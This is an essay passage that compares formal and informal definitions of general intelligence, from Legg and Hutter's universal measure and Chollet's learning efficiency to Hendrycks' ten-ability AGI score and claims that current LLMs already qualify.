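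The same dispute took place on an internet forum in 2014. The post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argued that people are far from general, because we would be hopeless at predicting a random complicated Turing machine. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict such a machine, and asked how people had mastered chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never prepared them. This second point is also the better half of Hassabis's case. Human history shows that we can learn a great many things, and that evidence doesn't depend on any claim about Turing machines.

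### Mastering every computable pattern

Keller's definition requires the ability that Hassabis describes. The theorems show that no algorithm can have this ability, provided that finding a regularity means settling on a correct program from examples. People meet the definition only if Keller's Creativity Hypothesis is true, and the arguments for that hypothesis are weak.

The definition also leaves almost nothing to measure. A system fails it if there is even one pattern the system can never find, and no finite test could show that there is no such pattern. In his 2023 essay for Against Professional Philosophy, Keller calls every learning algorithm "special". That puts the rule "always predict 0" in the same category as Legg's predictor that learns every sequence computable within an enormous time limit. Comparing two systems requires a scale that distinguishes degrees of generality.

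*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on cryptography, notes that limits of this kind apply to guarantees rather than individual cases. Keller's definition requires such a guarantee for a system to count as generally intelligent.

### A score over all computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter also consider everything computable, but they give systems a score instead of a pass or fail. They start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards in one environment never add up to more than 1. The agent's score is

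Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum covers every computable environment, including those whose responses are partly random.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program about a billionth. The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

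Legg and Hutter compare several simple agents to show that the score ranks agents sensibly. One environment is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over the first two steps, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or 3/64, while climbing and sliding earns 1/4. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb, but one that considers only the next reward prefers to rest. The agent that plans ahead generally gets a higher overall score, because many other environments also reward planning. Deep Blue scores below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because it can only play chess.

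The score depends on the *reference machine*, the universal machine whose programs determine K. Suppose that on one machine the shortest program for a maze has 10 bits and the shortest for a market has 30. An agent that gets the maximum reward in the maze and none in the market then scores about a million times as much on these two environments as an agent that does the reverse. On a machine with a built-in instruction for the market, the second agent could score higher. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had no way to single out one machine as correct. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that for any computable agent, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as we like.

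The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, is not computable. But the theorems do not rule out programs with high scores, even if we fix the reference machine in advance. The weights and rewards have finite totals, so nearly all of AIXI's score comes from finitely many environments and a finite number of steps in each. A program that stored AIXI's actions for those steps in a large enough table could come as close to the maximum as we like. Nobody could calculate the table in practice, but Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large table would count as intelligent if it performed well.

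This affects the Creativity Hypothesis. Legg and Hutter suggested that if people outscored the upper limit for feasible machines, this would prove that human thought has an uncomputable element. But for every score below the maximum, there is a program that beats it, so if people outscored every machine engineers could build, that would show only that the better programs are too large or too slow to be practical.

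Nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. The exact score is uncomputable because K is. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) developed a practical substitute that tests agents on a random sample of programs. The test can rank simple agents, but its results still depend on the language the programs are written in.

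### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, thinks it is a mistake to aim for universal intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb mountains and play basketball, although human bodies evolved mainly for life on the savanna. But fitness wouldn't help anyone survive on Venus. He thinks human thought is "general" in the same limited sense.

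We can find good short routes through a small number of points on a map, for example, because the task resembles finding our way around. If we have to find the *longest* route instead, we do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

Chollet also argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. After OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

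He therefore defines intelligence as the *efficiency* with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the score is the average over the tasks. Suppose two systems start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill on the same task. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other 190, the totals are 20 and 200, so the first system is ten times as intelligent on that task. The exact formula measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so like Legg and Hutter's score it is uncomputable, and researchers have to rely on tests such as ARC.

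Under Chollet's definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree, and anyone who uses the definition must name a range of tasks. He chooses the tasks people can do, since these are the only ones we know how to assess. The blind-spot theorems do not rule out a program that learns such tasks efficiently. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

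### Matching an educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take human abilities as the standard directly. To count as AGI in their sense, a system needs at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, based on a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of research with ability tests. Each ability counts for 10 points:

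| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These figures date from October 2025, before the mathematical discoveries of 2026, and are useful mainly for showing where the models were weak. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing what it learned from recent experience. The total can hide such a gap, since a system with full marks in everything else would score 90% even if it could never form a lasting memory.

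Legg and Hutter had objected to using human intelligence tests for machines, because a program might have a separate trick for each usual type of question and be useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by specifying the abilities and leaving testers free to use new questions, though a developer who knows the list of abilities can still train for it.

This definition is designed so that educated adults meet it, and no theorem rules out an algorithm that meets it too. In the seventh instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy*, published by Against Professional Philosophy, Keller concludes that algorithmic AI cannot achieve human-level intelligence. Even if the Creativity Hypothesis is true, that doesn't follow if "human-level" means passing tests like these, because a program could store good answers to any finite test. In practice a program would have to work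 out the answers, as people do, but the theorems don't rule that out either.

### Replacing the term

Goldfeder and colleagues object that definitions based on human abilities are circular, because they define generality by what people can do and then treat people as the model of it. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and argue that the usual ones fail. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment, and the definitions from Chollet and from Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent because they call a limited range of tasks general. They judge OpenAI's definition, which refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

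Their proposed replacement is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. They expect it to come from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They think the AI that does this should be a different one from the AI that folds laundry.

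The case against Legg and Hutter's definition is weak. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but Legg and Hutter had already answered that it does not apply to their definition, which doesn't weight all environments equally. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each gets almost none. But a system can use what it learns from one task on others. Someone who has learned to read does not have to divide that ability among all the books in a library. General-purpose models such as Claude contributed to the mathematical discoveries of 2026, so breadth does not always prevent expert performance, although a specialist may be cheaper or better at a particular job.

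The new term also requires more breadth than most definitions of AGI, since it covers every human task and others besides. Taken literally, it has a blind spot. Suppose the task is to predict the system's nemesis, the sequence that reverses every prediction the system makes. A person tossing a coin would be right about half the time, and the system could at best match that, by making hidden random choices. Nobody would pay for this work, and Goldfeder and colleagues mention only *important* human tasks in their abstract, which would exclude it. But they don't settle how to decide which tasks are important or useful, so someone has to specify the range of their definition too.

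### Do current systems already qualify?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that AGI has already arrived. Chen, Belkin and their two colleagues work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, or strong performance within each area.

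They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of people. No person is perfect or can do everything, and we can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can. They also don't think that making things up disqualifies large language models (LLMs), because we call people intelligent despite their false memories and biases. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

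They consider three levels of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels. They do not require the third, because few people reach it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later is some evidence for the third level, though a mathematician directed the search.

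Goldfeder and colleagues reply that language alone is not enough, and mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposed test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to argue that intelligence does not require physical skill. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and that their question is more of a problem than their answer.

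In January 2026 Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos. Within about two weeks of his statement, other serious people said that AGI had arrived. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had put GPT-5 a little over halfway to AGI. These verdicts can all be consistent with the same facts. A model that solves olympiad problems but can't remember yesterday's conversation has general intelligence if we count its range of expert skills, but not if we require every basic human ability.

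*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) suggests we should expect such profiles. Machines may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single field. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and no single scale can rank every system without arbitrary choices. If so, the ten separate scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are more informative than their total.

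### General over what?

Keller is right to take the word "general" seriously. The claim that a system can learn anything, or solve any solvable problem, is universal, and the theorems refute it for algorithms. His definition also has the merit of not depending on what people happen to be good at. Definitions that refer to "most" valuable work or to "useful" tasks are much vaguer, and a company could adjust them to suit its product.

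But "general" does not usually mean "universal". A general practitioner treats many illnesses and refers some patients to specialists, and we don't say that the first referral shows the doctor was a specialist all along. What the word does require is some indication of range, and the definitions differ mainly in the range they choose:

| Definition | Do the theorems rule it out for algorithms? | Do people meet it? | What is left to measure? |
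|---|---|---|---|
| Finding every computable pattern (Keller) | Yes | Only if the Creativity Hypothesis is true | Almost nothing |
| Weighted success in all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | No, programs can come as close to the maximum as we like | To an unknown degree | An approximate score that depends on the reference machine |
| Efficient learning over a stated range (Chollet) | No, if the range is human tasks | Yes, for human tasks | Skill gained from given knowledge and experience |
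| Abilities of an educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Educated adults do | Ten separate abilities |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Only if contrived tasks count | No, because it has to exceed them | Speed of learning |
| Breadth and depth like an individual person's (Chen and colleagues) | No | Yes | Performance at each level of evidence |

Shane Legg uses the narrower meaning even though he knows the theorems. He proved that no computable predictor is universal, and he helped devise a measure that covers every computable environment. Yet in December 2025 he said that "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028, The Decoder reports. To show that no algorithm can be an AGI in this sense, Keller would have to find a blind spot among those tasks.
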